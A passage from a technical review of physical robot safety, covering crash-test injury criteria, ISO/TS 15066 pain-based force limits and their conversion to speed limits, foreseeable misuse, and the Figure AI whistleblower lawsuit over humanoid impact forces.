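where *v* is the impact speed, *K* the stiffness of the contact, *M_H* the mass of the head and *M_R* the robot's effective mass, meaning how heavy it feels at the point of contact. As *M_R* grows, the fraction approaches *M_H* and the robot's mass drops out. The head is so light that it reaches the robot's speed within a few milliseconds, and after that the remaining mass has nothing to push against. An effective mass of 17 kg already produces 90% of the maximum force. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an infinitely heavy robot at 2 m/s to running into a wall at 7 km/h.

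The HIC scores are low because the impact speeds are low. In this model, the duration of the impact doesn't depend on speed, so HIC rises with speed to the power 2.5. An increase from 2.9 to 3.7 m/s should therefore multiply the score by 1.84, and the measured scores rose by a factor of 1.82. At 10 m/s, roughly where car crash tests begin, the largest robot would score nearly 3,000 by the same rule.

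Better software would not have softened these blows, because the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. The motors couldn't slow the arm in that time, even when a sensor on the arm registered the contact at once. In the team's simulations, more flexible joints didn't help either. The team recommends soft padding instead.

### Chest compression and clamping

HIC proved a poor predictor of injury to the rest of the body. For *The "DLR Crash Report"* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2009), the team returned to ADAC with the heavy robots and a full dummy. At just over 4 m/s, the 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots compressed the chest enough for a "very high" injury rating, even though the dummy was free to move away. In head impacts at about the same speed, HIC rose only slightly above the "very low" band.

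The chest is softer than the head, and the torso behind it is much heavier, so the robot keeps pressing the ribs in while the torso slowly starts to move. Contact with the chest lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head. Chest injury from the largest robot rose from "very low" to "low" at only 2 m/s. *Requirements for Safe Robots*, which the team wrote before these tests, had called chest impacts even less dangerous than head impacts. However, the new ranking leaves out the head's peak acceleration, which scored worse than the other head measurements.

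Bones in the face can also break at a low HIC. Using data from cadavers, Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a heavy robot could break the upper jaw at between 0.5 and 1 m/s. They assumed the stiffest contact in the literature and think their limits are too cautious by about a factor of two. Many facial fractures don't count as serious on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, but few people would accept one from a household robot.

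Clamping is more dangerous still. If a wall holds the head in place, the head can't move away and the force in the spring model becomes

$$F_{max} = v\sqrt{K M_R}$$

This no longer levels off as the robot gets heavier. The table compares the two situations. The third column gives the first formula's results for a 4 kg head, and the last column gives DLR's simulated forces.

| Robot's weight | Effective mass | Share of maximum force, free head | Force on clamped forehead at 2 m/s |
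|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kg | 4 kg | 71% | 3.5 kN |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 87% | 6.9 kN |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 16.3 kN |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | nearly 100% | 86.3 kN |

In the simulation, all four robots would break the upper jaw, and all but the lightest would break the forehead. The team demonstrated this by cracking a coconut with the 235 kg robot, since a coconut breaks at about the same force as a forehead. They also cite data from the US car workers' union indicating that most robot injuries involve clamping. If so, the free head impact that researchers studied first is not the typical accident.

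Even a light, slow arm could in theory break a bone when it is almost straight. Near that position, a small torque at the joints produces a very large push along the arm, much as straightening the knees lifts a heavy load. The arm breaks a clamped bone if the bone reaches its breaking force before the arm passes through the straight position. For a rigid arm, this requires contact at a distance from that position of at least

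$$d = \frac{F_{fracture}}{K_{bone}}$$

For an upper jaw that breaks at 660 newtons and has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, *d* is only 6.6 mm.

DLR tested the lightweight arm on a clamped dummy, and neither the head nor the chest reached its injury limit. The largest chest compression was 11.95 mm, about half the 22 mm at which a car starts to lose points with Euro NCAP. When contact began close to the arm's straight position, the chest gave way and the arm passed through that position. When contact began further away, the motors reached their maximum torque and a safety stop engaged. Collision detection worked well, unlike in the fast blows, because clamping is slow enough for the robot to react. The result is reassuring for this arm but doesn't show that heavier arms are safe, because DLR only simulated their clamping forces.

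### The proposed standard tests

Haddadin and colleagues proposed standard tests so that buyers and regulators could compare robots. A robot would strike a sitting and a standing dummy from the front, side and rear, at speeds up to the robot's maximum. It would hit the head and chest and, in some set-ups, the abdomen and pelvis. Testers would use the Hybrid III dummy for frontal impacts, a side-impact dummy for side impacts, and a dummy designed to measure whiplash for rear impacts.

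Testers would also put a barrier in the dummy's path and raise it until the readings stopped getting worse or the dummy was about to break. In DLR's trials, raising the barrier from 80 to 160 mm nearly doubled the compression force on the neck, from 670 to 1,296 newtons. This search for the most harmful way the robot could hit someone is worst-case elicitation inside a conditional test.

The proposal has large gaps. It leaves out the arms and legs, and the team said cuts and bruises needed their own standard test. It also aims head blows at the head's centre of gravity, so they would cause little rotation, which HIC already ignores. The team argued from their findings that the industrial robot standard of the time, which offered a 0.25 m/s speed limit as one way to comply, was too strict. That argument is fair for a blunt blow to an adult head that is free to move, but much weaker for clamping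 or tools.

### A delivery robot and a three-year-old

DLR's dummy represented an adult man. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022), Paez-Granados and Billard reported tests of machines that share pavements with people of all ages, using a wheeled mobility device for people who can't use their legs. The device weighed 60 kg empty, about as much as a small delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board. A rail system drove it into a standing child dummy, which weighed 15 kg and represented a child of about three, and into an adult male Hybrid III. The point of contact was a flat nylon plate.

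The speeds were 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest represents a person walking at about 1.5 m/s into a device coming the other way at about 1.6 m/s, so neither has to be moving unusually fast.

| Speed | Head, 133 kg | Chest, 60 kg | Chest, 133 kg | Head in the fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | HIC 10, 0% | 5.5 mm, 0.4% | 6.0 mm, 0.5% | 38–62% |
| 1.5 m/s | HIC 44, 0.1% | 8.3 mm, 1.1% | 9.3 mm, 1.6% | 7–68% |
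| 3.1 m/s | HIC 549, 14% | 23.5 mm, 32% | 27.6 mm, 51% | 0.3–99% |

Only the HIC scores and chest deflections are measurements. The percentages are estimated risks of serious injury (AIS3+), based on adult injury curves that the researchers scaled to a child.

The estimated chest risk depends heavily on the choice of curve. Paez-Granados and Billard also cite European chest limits for this child dummy, which put a 20% risk at 33 mm and a 50% risk at 46 mm. By those limits, both blows at 3.1 m/s would carry a risk below 20%. The European limits come from children restrained by shoulder belts, and the researchers chose the more cautious adult curve. The 14% risk for the head is also uncertain. The formula in their supplement gives about 31% for a HIC of 549, while the limit they quote for the dummy, a HIC of 500, is supposed to correspond to 5%.

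The difference between the 32% and 51% risks for the chest is also uncertain. The 133 kg device hit the chest again slightly faster, at 3.2 m/s, but the deflection was only 25.3 mm and the estimated risk fell to 40%. Each combination was tested only once or twice, so some of the apparent effect of mass could be ordinary variation.

Speed had a much clearer effect. Doubling it from 1.5 to 3.1 m/s raised HIC twelvefold and almost tripled the chest deflection. The child's HIC of 549 is four times what DLR's 2,350 kg robot produced on an adult head at 2.9 m/s. In the spring model, the child's lighter head and the slightly higher speed would raise the adult's score only to between 200 and 250. A stiffer contact presumably explains the rest of the difference.

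In the adult tests, the device hit the lower leg. The estimated risk of a moderate injury, such as a broken shin, was 8% at 1.0 m/s, 15% at 1.5 m/s and between 22% and 33% across three impacts at 3.1 m/s. Under a different criterion, which uses only the compression force along the bone, the estimated risk of a fracture was a few per cent at most.

To cover other speeds, weights and materials, the researchers fitted a computer model to the three blows to the child dummy's head. The model reproduces HIC to within about 6% at the two higher speeds but is off by 32% at the lowest. Its HIC levels off as mass increases, as in DLR's work, and changes little above 20 kg. The model also predicts that a rubber surface would cut HIC by up to 93% compared with nylon, but the researchers tested only nylon.

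For a young child walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the model's estimated threshold for concussion is a robot speed of only 0.15 m/s, which gives an impact speed of 1.65 m/s. Most of that speed is the child's own, so a child who walked into a parked robot would come close to the same threshold.

### Falls after the impact

At 1.0 m/s, the blow itself carried an estimated risk of serious injury of 0.5% or less. But the child dummy then fell onto concrete, and the risk of serious head injury averaged about 50% in the four falls that followed blows at that speed. The risk exceeded 50% in seven of the child dummy's 14 falls. Three of the 14 falls produced a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) value above 6,000, all after fast blows to the chest that threw the dummy forward.

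The severity of a fall depended heavily on how the dummy landed. One of the blows at 3.1 m/s led to a fall with a risk of only 0.3%. The three adult falls carried risks of 0.4%, 78% and almost zero, in order of increasing speed.

These figures assume a limp fall. A standing dummy can't step back, grab something or put its hands out, so it fell every time, and nobody knows how often a real child would fall that way. But the risk from such a fall is so high that falls could matter even if they were rare. If one child in fifty fell like the dummy after a blow at 1.0 m/s, falls would add a risk of about 1%, roughly twice that of the worst direct blow, and a tester who stopped recording after the first contact would miss most of the expected harm.

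### What carries over from cars

HIC carries over reasonably well to blunt blows to an adult's unclamped head, where a low score is good evidence against a serious skull injury. It doesn't help much in choosing between two slow robots, because both will score near zero. When a robot slowly crushes a head, the head hardly accelerates, so HIC would be close to zero even as the skull broke, and testers need to measure force instead. Chest deflection is more useful than HIC because it responds to both blows and slow crushing.

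Injury also depends on the shape of the contact, which affects the stress that cuts and bruises skin. HIC doesn't measure this stress. Park, Haddadin and colleagues, in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, modelled cadaver experiments in which rounded objects of the same mass hit the forehead at the same speed. The peak force was 4.3 kN for an object with a 30 mm radius and 4.1 kN for one with an 8 mm radius, but the smaller radius roughly doubled the stress, from 13.6 to 27.0 MPa.

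Ordinary crash dummies can't show those injuries, so researchers use animal tissue. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports 720 impacts on unclamped pig feet, used as stand-ins for human hands, with edged and pointed shapes at 0.25 to 2.0 m/s. The injuries differed significantly from those in earlier tests with clamped specimens, so a limit for clamped body parts can't simply be reused for unclamped ones. To test blades, researchers have used dead hedgehogs. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* found that, with one exception, the mowers had to touch an animal to detect it. Some then turned away without hurting it, while others caused injuries.

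The Hybrid III also has problems when used outside car crash tests. *Impact analysis assessment of UAS collision with a human body*, a study of drone impacts, cites comparisons in which the dummy's neck was two to four times stiffer than those of cadavers. *Experimental Investigation and Safety Classification Evaluation of Small Drone Collision with Humans* describes simulations in which the dummy's head responded less than cadaver heads did. A tester could therefore underestimate head injuries and misjudge neck injuries, even for an adult the same size as the dummy.

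The car industry's tools are even weaker for small children. The child dummy had no sensors in its lower legs, and those in its pelvis measured only acceleration, which isn't enough to estimate injury from a blunt blow. Paez-Granados and Billard didn't strike its abdomen, so their tests don't cover the accident described in Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) does score head impacts for children and small adults outside the car separately from those for other adults.

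Older people are easier to allow for in a direct blow, because testers can use the same dummy and lower the injury limit, as Euro NCAP does for older drivers. Using the compression criterion, Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that the risk of a broken shin is about 1.7 times as high for people over 70 as for those under 40. Lowering the limit doesn't help with falls, though, because the dummy can't show whether an older person would keep their balance.

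Better dummies are possible. *Vulnerable like a cyclist*, from the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes a dummy for pedestrian and cyclist accidents whose bones, according to its manufacturer, break at about the same load as human bones. In the NIST talk *Some ideas to evaluate safety of robot*, a designer of car crash dummies proposed a simple dummy specifically for robot tests, with versions the size of a three-year-old and a twelve-year-old.

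*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasised collision avoidance, flexible mechanisms and control systems that cope with faults and falls. Some newer impact tests are designed to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) evaluated a controller on more than 5,000 humanoid falls and reduced the peak contact force between the robot and the ground by 68%. A controller that twists a falling robot to protect its head and hands could still drop it on a child, and the force on the robot would not show how badly the child was hurt.

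## Contact force limits for robots that work beside people

A robot that works beside someone may bump into them every day, so factories use a much stricter limit than crash injury criteria, which suit rare events. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In three of its four operating modes, the robot stops when someone comes near, keeps its distance, or moves only when guided by hand. In the fourth, power and force limiting, the robot may touch people while it works, but any unintended contact must stay below the onset of pain.

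An engineer who uses this mode assumes that contact happens, as in a crash test, and slows the robot until the contact would be acceptable. The engineer doesn't have to predict what the robot or the worker will do.

### How researchers measured pain

The limits on pressure come from a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, who were tested at 29 places on the body. *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, from the German statutory accident insurer DGUV, summarises the study. A device pressed a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force until it hurt, and a film on the probe recorded how the pressure was distributed. Half the subjects felt pain at the chewing muscle by 15 newtons (N), and at the pad of the index finger by 58 N. At the finger, a tenth of them felt pain by 35 N, while another tenth felt none until 102 N.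 The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises.

"Below the onset of pain" describes the resulting limits only loosely. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, ISO uses the 75th percentile of people's thresholds, the load at which three quarters of them already feel pain. The Mainz figures fit this, since the pressure limit for the index finger of the weaker hand is 270 N/cm², but half the subjects felt pain there by 185 N/cm². A robot that just meets the limit would therefore hurt most people slightly but would be unlikely to injure them.

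ISO also limits the total force, because a broad, blunt surface can hurt someone without producing a high pressure anywhere. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain how the two limits combine. If *p* is the pressure limit, *F* the force limit and *A* the area of contact, the permitted force is

$$F_{allowed}(A) = \min(pA,\; F)$$

The limits for the face are 110 N/cm² of pressure and 65 N of force. The force limit is stricter when the contact area is larger than about 0.6 cm². The pressure limit is stricter for smaller areas, so a corner of 0.1 cm² can press with at most 11 N.

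The force limits have a weaker basis. According to KANBrief (2014), the newsletter of a German commission on safety standards, the commission asked the Fraunhofer IFF research institute to collect limits published since 1945. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, describe a search of more than 800 sources that found only a few usable studies of impacts on volunteers. They concluded that the literature could not supply the limits. ISO still needed limits, so it published provisional ones. It set the limits for brief impacts at twice the clamping limits, except for the head.

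### From force to speed

A robot's controller can set the robot's speed but not the force of a future collision, so a force limit has to be converted into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) work through this conversion in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They use the same spring model as DLR, with effective masses *m_R* for the robot and *m_H* for the body part, and stiffness *k* for the soft tissue between them.

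Suppose the robot hits a stationary body part at speed *v*. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy lost by that moment has gone into the tissue:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)v_*^2 = \tfrac12\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

Here μ is the reduced mass of the pair. A spring compressed with force *F* holds an energy of *F*²/2*k*, so the force reaches its limit when

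$$\frac{F^2}{2k} = \tfrac12\mu v^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}}$$

Whether the body part then bounces off doesn't affect the peak force, which has already occurred. ISO's derivation assumes that it doesn't bounce, but Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the force limits for a hand as 280 N in the first half-second of contact and 140 N after that. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits the hand, their reduced mass is 10 × 0.6/10.6 = 0.57 kg. The 280 N limit then permits a speed of 280/√(75,000 × 0.57), or about 1.4 m/s, which is roughly walking pace.

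The table repeats the calculation for other contacts with the same robot. The values for the face and lower leg come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, by ISO's formula | 140 N | 0.57 kg | 0.68 m/s |
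| Hand, clamped and unable to move | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Lower leg, brief impact | 260 N | 8.8 kg | 0.36 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 3.1 kg | 0.14 m/s |

The second and third rows differ because of a flaw in ISO's formula that Zanella and colleagues point out. For clamping, ISO lowers the permitted force but leaves the mass of the hand in the formula, as if the hand could still move away. For a trapped hand, as for DLR's clamped head, the robot's whole effective mass counts. At the 0.68 m/s that the formula permits, the force on a trapped hand would be about 590 N, more than four times the limit. An engineer who relied on the formula instead of measuring the force with a fixed instrument would miss this.

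The inputs are uncertain too. ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts, plus its load, but the true value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative" because the estimate is often much too high. Zanella and colleagues add that the estimate is too low in some postures, which makes the limit unsafe. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two robots down onto a measuring device and found that the impact force varied by more than 100% across a robot's workspace.

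The stiffness values come from the same literature survey as the force limits. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) note in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that nobody had checked the stiffness values on people. They warn that testers who combined newer force limits with the old stiffness values would get wrong results, which could put workers at risk.

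### Later experiments on volunteers

Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF tested more than 100 people to replace the provisional limits. It used the same device as Mainz for clamping and a pendulum for impacts, which the experimenters released from greater and greater heights until a blow hurt. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles beforehand. Behrens and Elkmann published preliminary limits in 2019:

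| Blunt contact | Clamping: ISO | Clamping: Fraunhofer | Impact: ISO | Impact: Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 130–190 N | 280 N | 270–500 N |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 110–150 N | 260 N | 290–300 N |
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 N | 50 N | 65 N | 70 N |

ISO's provisional limits for these parts of the body are fairly well supported. If anything, the new limits would allow a robot to hit a hand slightly harder.

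ISO's impact limits are less well supported for the upper arm and thigh. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports tests on 37 men aged 19 to 32, using a pendulum of about 13 kg with either a wedge or a wide cylinder on the front. Its limits were lower than ISO's, and Fraunhofer's were lower still, so both experiments support tightening the standard. Fraunhofer strapped the body part in place and used a smaller contact surface, which may account for part of the gap between the two experiments.

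When Fraunhofer repeated the Mainz clamping tests on ten people, the pressure limits came out lower at every body site except the pelvis, and less than half as high at most of them. The limit for the palm fell from 260 to 70 N/cm², and the limit for the chewing muscle fell from 110 to 30 N/cm². This was the larger surprise, because the pressure limits were supposed to be the reliable ones. Ten people are too few to settle this, but if the new limits are even roughly right, the existing limits for small or edged surfaces are far too lenient.

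Other researchers want looser limits. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, call the current ones extremely restrictive in terms of efficiency. They clamped 40 men in their twenties at the 29 sites and recorded when the pressure began to hurt and when the men could bear no more. A limit based on the second measurement would let robots move faster, but only by accepting more pain, and healthy young men are a poor basis for deciding how much pain is acceptable for a whole workforce.

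A limit based on injury instead of pain would require a reliable way to detect injury. Behrens and Elkmann also ran a pilot study in which they struck people's arms and hands until a bruise or swelling appeared, and they warn that inspecting the skin misses injuries that an MRI scan would show.

None of this has changed the limits in the standard yet. ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, along with guidance on grippers and on loading machines by hand. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes an intention to include verified limits, but according to Zanella and colleagues, ISO copied the old methods and limits unchanged into an annex of Part 2.

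### The cost in speed

The main objection to these limits is that they make robots too slow to be worth buying. If a robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, or whether it might trap someone, its speed has to stay within the limit for a trapped face. Zanella and colleagues calculated that a Franka Panda, a common research arm, could move at about 1.5 m/s when hitting a chest that was free to move, but may never exceed 0.10 m/s under the most cautious assumptions.

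This drawback comes largely from not knowing where the person is. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety layer that tracks the person and calculates everywhere the robot and each part of the person's body could be in the next moments. It assumes people can move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. If contact is possible, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part and limits the robot's energy accordingly. If the next movement would exceed the limit, the robot switches to a braking movement the software has already checked.

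To measure how much the safety layer restricts a robot's movement, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws next to a stationary robot. They then simulated how the robot would have moved around them. With the safety layer, it completed 93% of the movement it would have made without any restriction. A robot held to a constant 0.25 m/s completed 39%, and one that stopped before every possible contact completed 59%. In a trial with a real robot, the figure for the safety layer was 94%.

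This answers most of the objection, at least for a workplace that can afford the sensors. The laboratory used a motion-capture system, and the safety guarantee holds only if the maximum error in the person's measured position is known. A small factory without such a system must still either run the robot slowly or fence it off.

Limiting a robot to a constant 0.25 m/s doesn't guarantee safe contact either, although Thumm and colleagues report that ISO treats contact below that speed as safe in one of its modes. By the formula above, a 10 kg robot moving at 0.25 m/s would hit a face with about 120 N, nearly twice the limit.

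### Knives, hot drinks, dropped loads and children

The pain limits assume a fairly smooth surface. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp contacts in this mode, and Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* notes that a force-limited robot handling a knife would still need guarding. Zanella and colleagues explain that the 2025 revision goes further. ISO no longer describes robots themselves as collaborative, only their applications, because buyers had come to believe that collaborative robots were inherently safe.

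Thumm and colleagues include sharp shapes, using limits from skin injury experiments. For a trapped hand, they allow 0.49 joules (J) from a blunt surface and 0.02 J from an edge, which lowers the maximum speed of a 10 kg robot from 0.31 to 0.06 m/s. When the hand can move away, they allow more energy from a wedge (2 J) than from a blunt surface (0.49 J). The wedge limit is for skin damage and the blunt limit is for pain, so a robot within both limits could still hurt someone quite badly with the wedge.

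A robot that pours hot coffee over someone's arm exerts almost no force. If it drops a 2 kg pan from one metre, the pan lands with about 20 J, forty times the blunt limit for a hand, even if the robot's arm was moving slowly. The formula counts a load as part of the robot's mass only while the robot is holding it. ISO 10218-2 does not cover loads such as molten metal and acids, or places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

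Children are outside the scope, and the Mainz study tested only adults. DGUV cautions that its results don't readily transfer even to adults who are ill. A child's height matters as much as a child's pain threshold. An engineer might set a robot that moves at the height of a kitchen worktop to 1.36 m/s because it will mostly hit adults' hands. A small child's face is at roughly the same height, and a blow to the face at that speed would reach about 650 N, ten times the limit, even using the adult values.

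ISO/TS 15066 doesn't apply to robots outside industry, although its principles can be useful there (ISO, 2016). A household robot maker that advertises compliance with it is therefore applying a limit that ISO wrote for trained adults at work.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Someone has to decide which contacts to plan for. ISO 12100, the general design standard for machines, requires designers to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that is unintended but readily predictable. In the notation used earlier for the harm *H(s)* in a situation *s*, the designer has to control

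$$\max_{s \,\in\, \text{intended use}\,\cup\,\text{foreseeable misuse}} H(s)$$

This is a third standard, between the worst case and ordinary use. Like worst-case elicitation, it applies regardless of how often a situation occurs, so a designer has to consider a worker who reaches past the gripper to clear a jam, even though most workers don't. But unlike an unrestricted search, it excludes someone who rewires the controller to hurt a colleague.

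The idea of foreseeable misuse already affects how engineers use the pain limits. Behrens and Pliske say that the pressure limits are for semi-sharp robot parts that people are likely to touch through such misuse. They also argue that robots without fences reduce one common kind of misuse because there is no guard to bypass.

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It replaces a 2006 directive that contained the same duty and, according to its text as corrected in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027.

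Deciding what is "readily predictable" is easier for a press than for a robot that follows spoken instructions. Factories have records of how people bypass guards, but nobody has comparable records of what people will tell a household robot to do. It does seem safe to predict that children will tell it to chase them. Until makers have such records, they could treat a fairly wide range of silly or careless instructions as foreseeable and exclude only those that take skill or persistence to find.

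The concept also covers only what people do. If a robot picks up a knife that nobody asked for, nobody has misused the robot. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem through separate requirements. Manufacturers must assess foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, and must keep machines with self-evolving behaviour within their defined task and movement space. It is less clear how these requirements apply to a policy that a company trains once and then leaves unchanged.

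### When the policy's choices stop mattering

A force limit can make a learned policy's choices irrelevant to one kind of harm. Thumm and colleagues designed their safety layer to sit between any controller and the motors, and based it on earlier work with robots trained by reinforcement learning. The policy may ask for a fast swing at someone's head, but the robot will carry out only the part of the movement that stays within the energy limit. A tester then has no need to find the instruction that would provoke the swing, or to estimate how often people give it. For blunt contact,

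$$\text{expected harm per hour} \le \text{contacts per hour} \times \text{harm of the worst permitted contact}$$

whatever the policy does. Retraining the policy doesn't invalidate the result either, unlike a record of accident-free hours.

This works only if the limit is independent of the policy. If the same neural network chose the movements and judged whether a person was nearby, one mistake could both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the limit from applying. The limit also has to suit whatever the robot is holding. On a production line, an engineer knows which gripper and parts the robot will use, but a robot running a general-purpose policy may pick up a sponge or a pair of scissors, which changes the shape and weight of what might hit someone. The safety layer would have to recognise the object reliably or always assume that it is sharp. Assuming a sharp tool hardly restricted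 the robot in Thumm and colleagues' simulations, where it still completed 92.5% of its movement because most possible contacts left the person free to move away.

The inequality also doesn't limit the number of contacts. A policy that tapped a worker on the arm two hundred times a day could stay within every limit and still be unbearable. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards don't cover strain from prolonged or repeated contact, so testers still have to measure how the robot behaves in ordinary use.

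The force limit does very little to prevent accidents with the pan, the coffee or the knife left within a toddler's reach. A tester has to examine the robot's policy, either by searching for instructions and scenes that lead to such accidents or by sampling the ones the robot will ordinarily encounter.

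## Humanoid robots, falls and the Figure AI lawsuit

Limiting contact force is harder for a humanoid robot than for an arm bolted to a bench. A humanoid has to be strong enough to carry useful loads, and it can fall on someone even when its motors are off. The best-known dispute about humanoid strength is a lawsuit over Figure 02, a robot made by the Californian company Figure AI.

### What the complaint alleges

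Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The complaint, which Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes at length, alleges that in impact tests in July 2025 the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", and that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* presents the pain-threshold figure as a measurement and the skull-fracture figure as Gruendel's estimate.

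In the complaint, Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) lists further allegations, including that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head and that employees stood near the robots without the required barriers.

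Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". None of the claims had gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

A trial might not settle the engineering question. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, describes three legal claims, all about retaliation and dismissal. One relies on a legal protection for employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. A jury could therefore find for Gruendel without deciding whether the robot can break a skull, or find for Figure even if the robot can. Repeating the tests would also be difficult, because Figure melted down most of its Figure 02 robots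 in 2026 to protect details of the hardware. The successor model, Figure 03, has softer materials and might hit less hard.

### How much force the ratios imply

Neither ratio gives a force in newtons, and the conversion depends heavily on the part of the body. Twenty times ISO's 65 N pain limit for the face is 1,300 N, about twice the 660 N at which an upper jaw breaks in the data DLR used. But the forehead in DLR's simulations survived 3,500 N. Twenty times the limit for a brief blow to the hand is 5,600 N, which might break a forehead but is still less than twice 3,500 N.

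If "skull" means the forehead, a force more than twice its strength would exceed 7,000 N. The pain threshold behind the first ratio would then have to be above 350 N, higher than ISO's limits for the face, hand or lower leg. Gruendel may have had good reasons for his choices, but anyone checking the estimate would need to know which threshold and bone he used.

The measuring instrument matters too. An instrument fixed to a bench can't move away from a blow, whereas a head usually can. In DLR's spring model, with the same contact stiffness and speed, the two peak forces are related by

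$$\frac{F_{free}}{F_{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{M_H}{M_R+M_H}}$$

where *M_H* is the mass of the head and *M_R* the effective mass of the robot's fist. If the fist feels like 5 kg and the head weighs 4 kg, the ratio is 0.67. A reading of twice the fracture force on a fixed instrument would then correspond to about 1.3 times the fracture force on a free head, so the bone would still break. A head against a wall would take the full force.

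### What one impact test can establish

If Gruendel's measurement is right, one valid run is enough to show that Figure 02 could produce an impact that severe. That run doesn't show how often people would be exposed to the robot or how often it would strike someone.

How the testers made the arm move also matters. An engineer can command the joints directly and swing the arm at its top speed. If the test bypassed a lower speed limit in the robot's ordinary software, the robot could hit that hard in use only if the limit failed. If the test ran the ordinary software, one wrong output from the learned policy might cause an equally hard hit.

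The alleged punch is more relevant to frequency, since it happened during a malfunction with an employee nearby. Even so, one event gives a very rough rate. If robots produce such events independently and one occurs in *T* hours of operation, the 95% confidence interval for the hourly rate is

$$\frac{0.025}{T} \;\text{ to }\; \frac{5.6}{T}$$

The upper end is about 220 times the lower end, even assuming that someone knows *T* and has recorded every event. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal incident-reporting system when he arrived, and that later nobody was tracking near misses. For estimating risk, this allegation is arguably as serious as the one about skulls, because a company can't recover near misses that nobody recorded, while it can repeat an impact test in an afternoon.

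Figure said in September 2026 that its robots had completed 237 of 420 typical-use household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained them, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. This rate measures finished chores, so a robot that stops safely halfway through the laundry and one that knocks over a child would both count as failures. Even if nobody was hurt in any of the 420 trials, the rule of three would still allow an injury rate of up to 0.7% per trial, or about one injury every seven weeks in a household that gives its robot three chores a day.

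### Why cutting the power is not safe

Engineers normally consider a machine safe when its power is off. When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the brakes engage and hold the arm in place. Kalil reports Gruendel's allegation that Figure dropped its plans to certify its emergency stop. But even with a certified stop, a walking robot that loses power while balancing falls over.

Locking the joints would keep a motionless robot upright as long as its centre of mass was above the area covered by its feet. It usually won't work in the middle of a stride. Engineers often model walking as an inverted pendulum, with the centre of mass at a constant height *l* above the ground:

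$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{l}(x-p)$$

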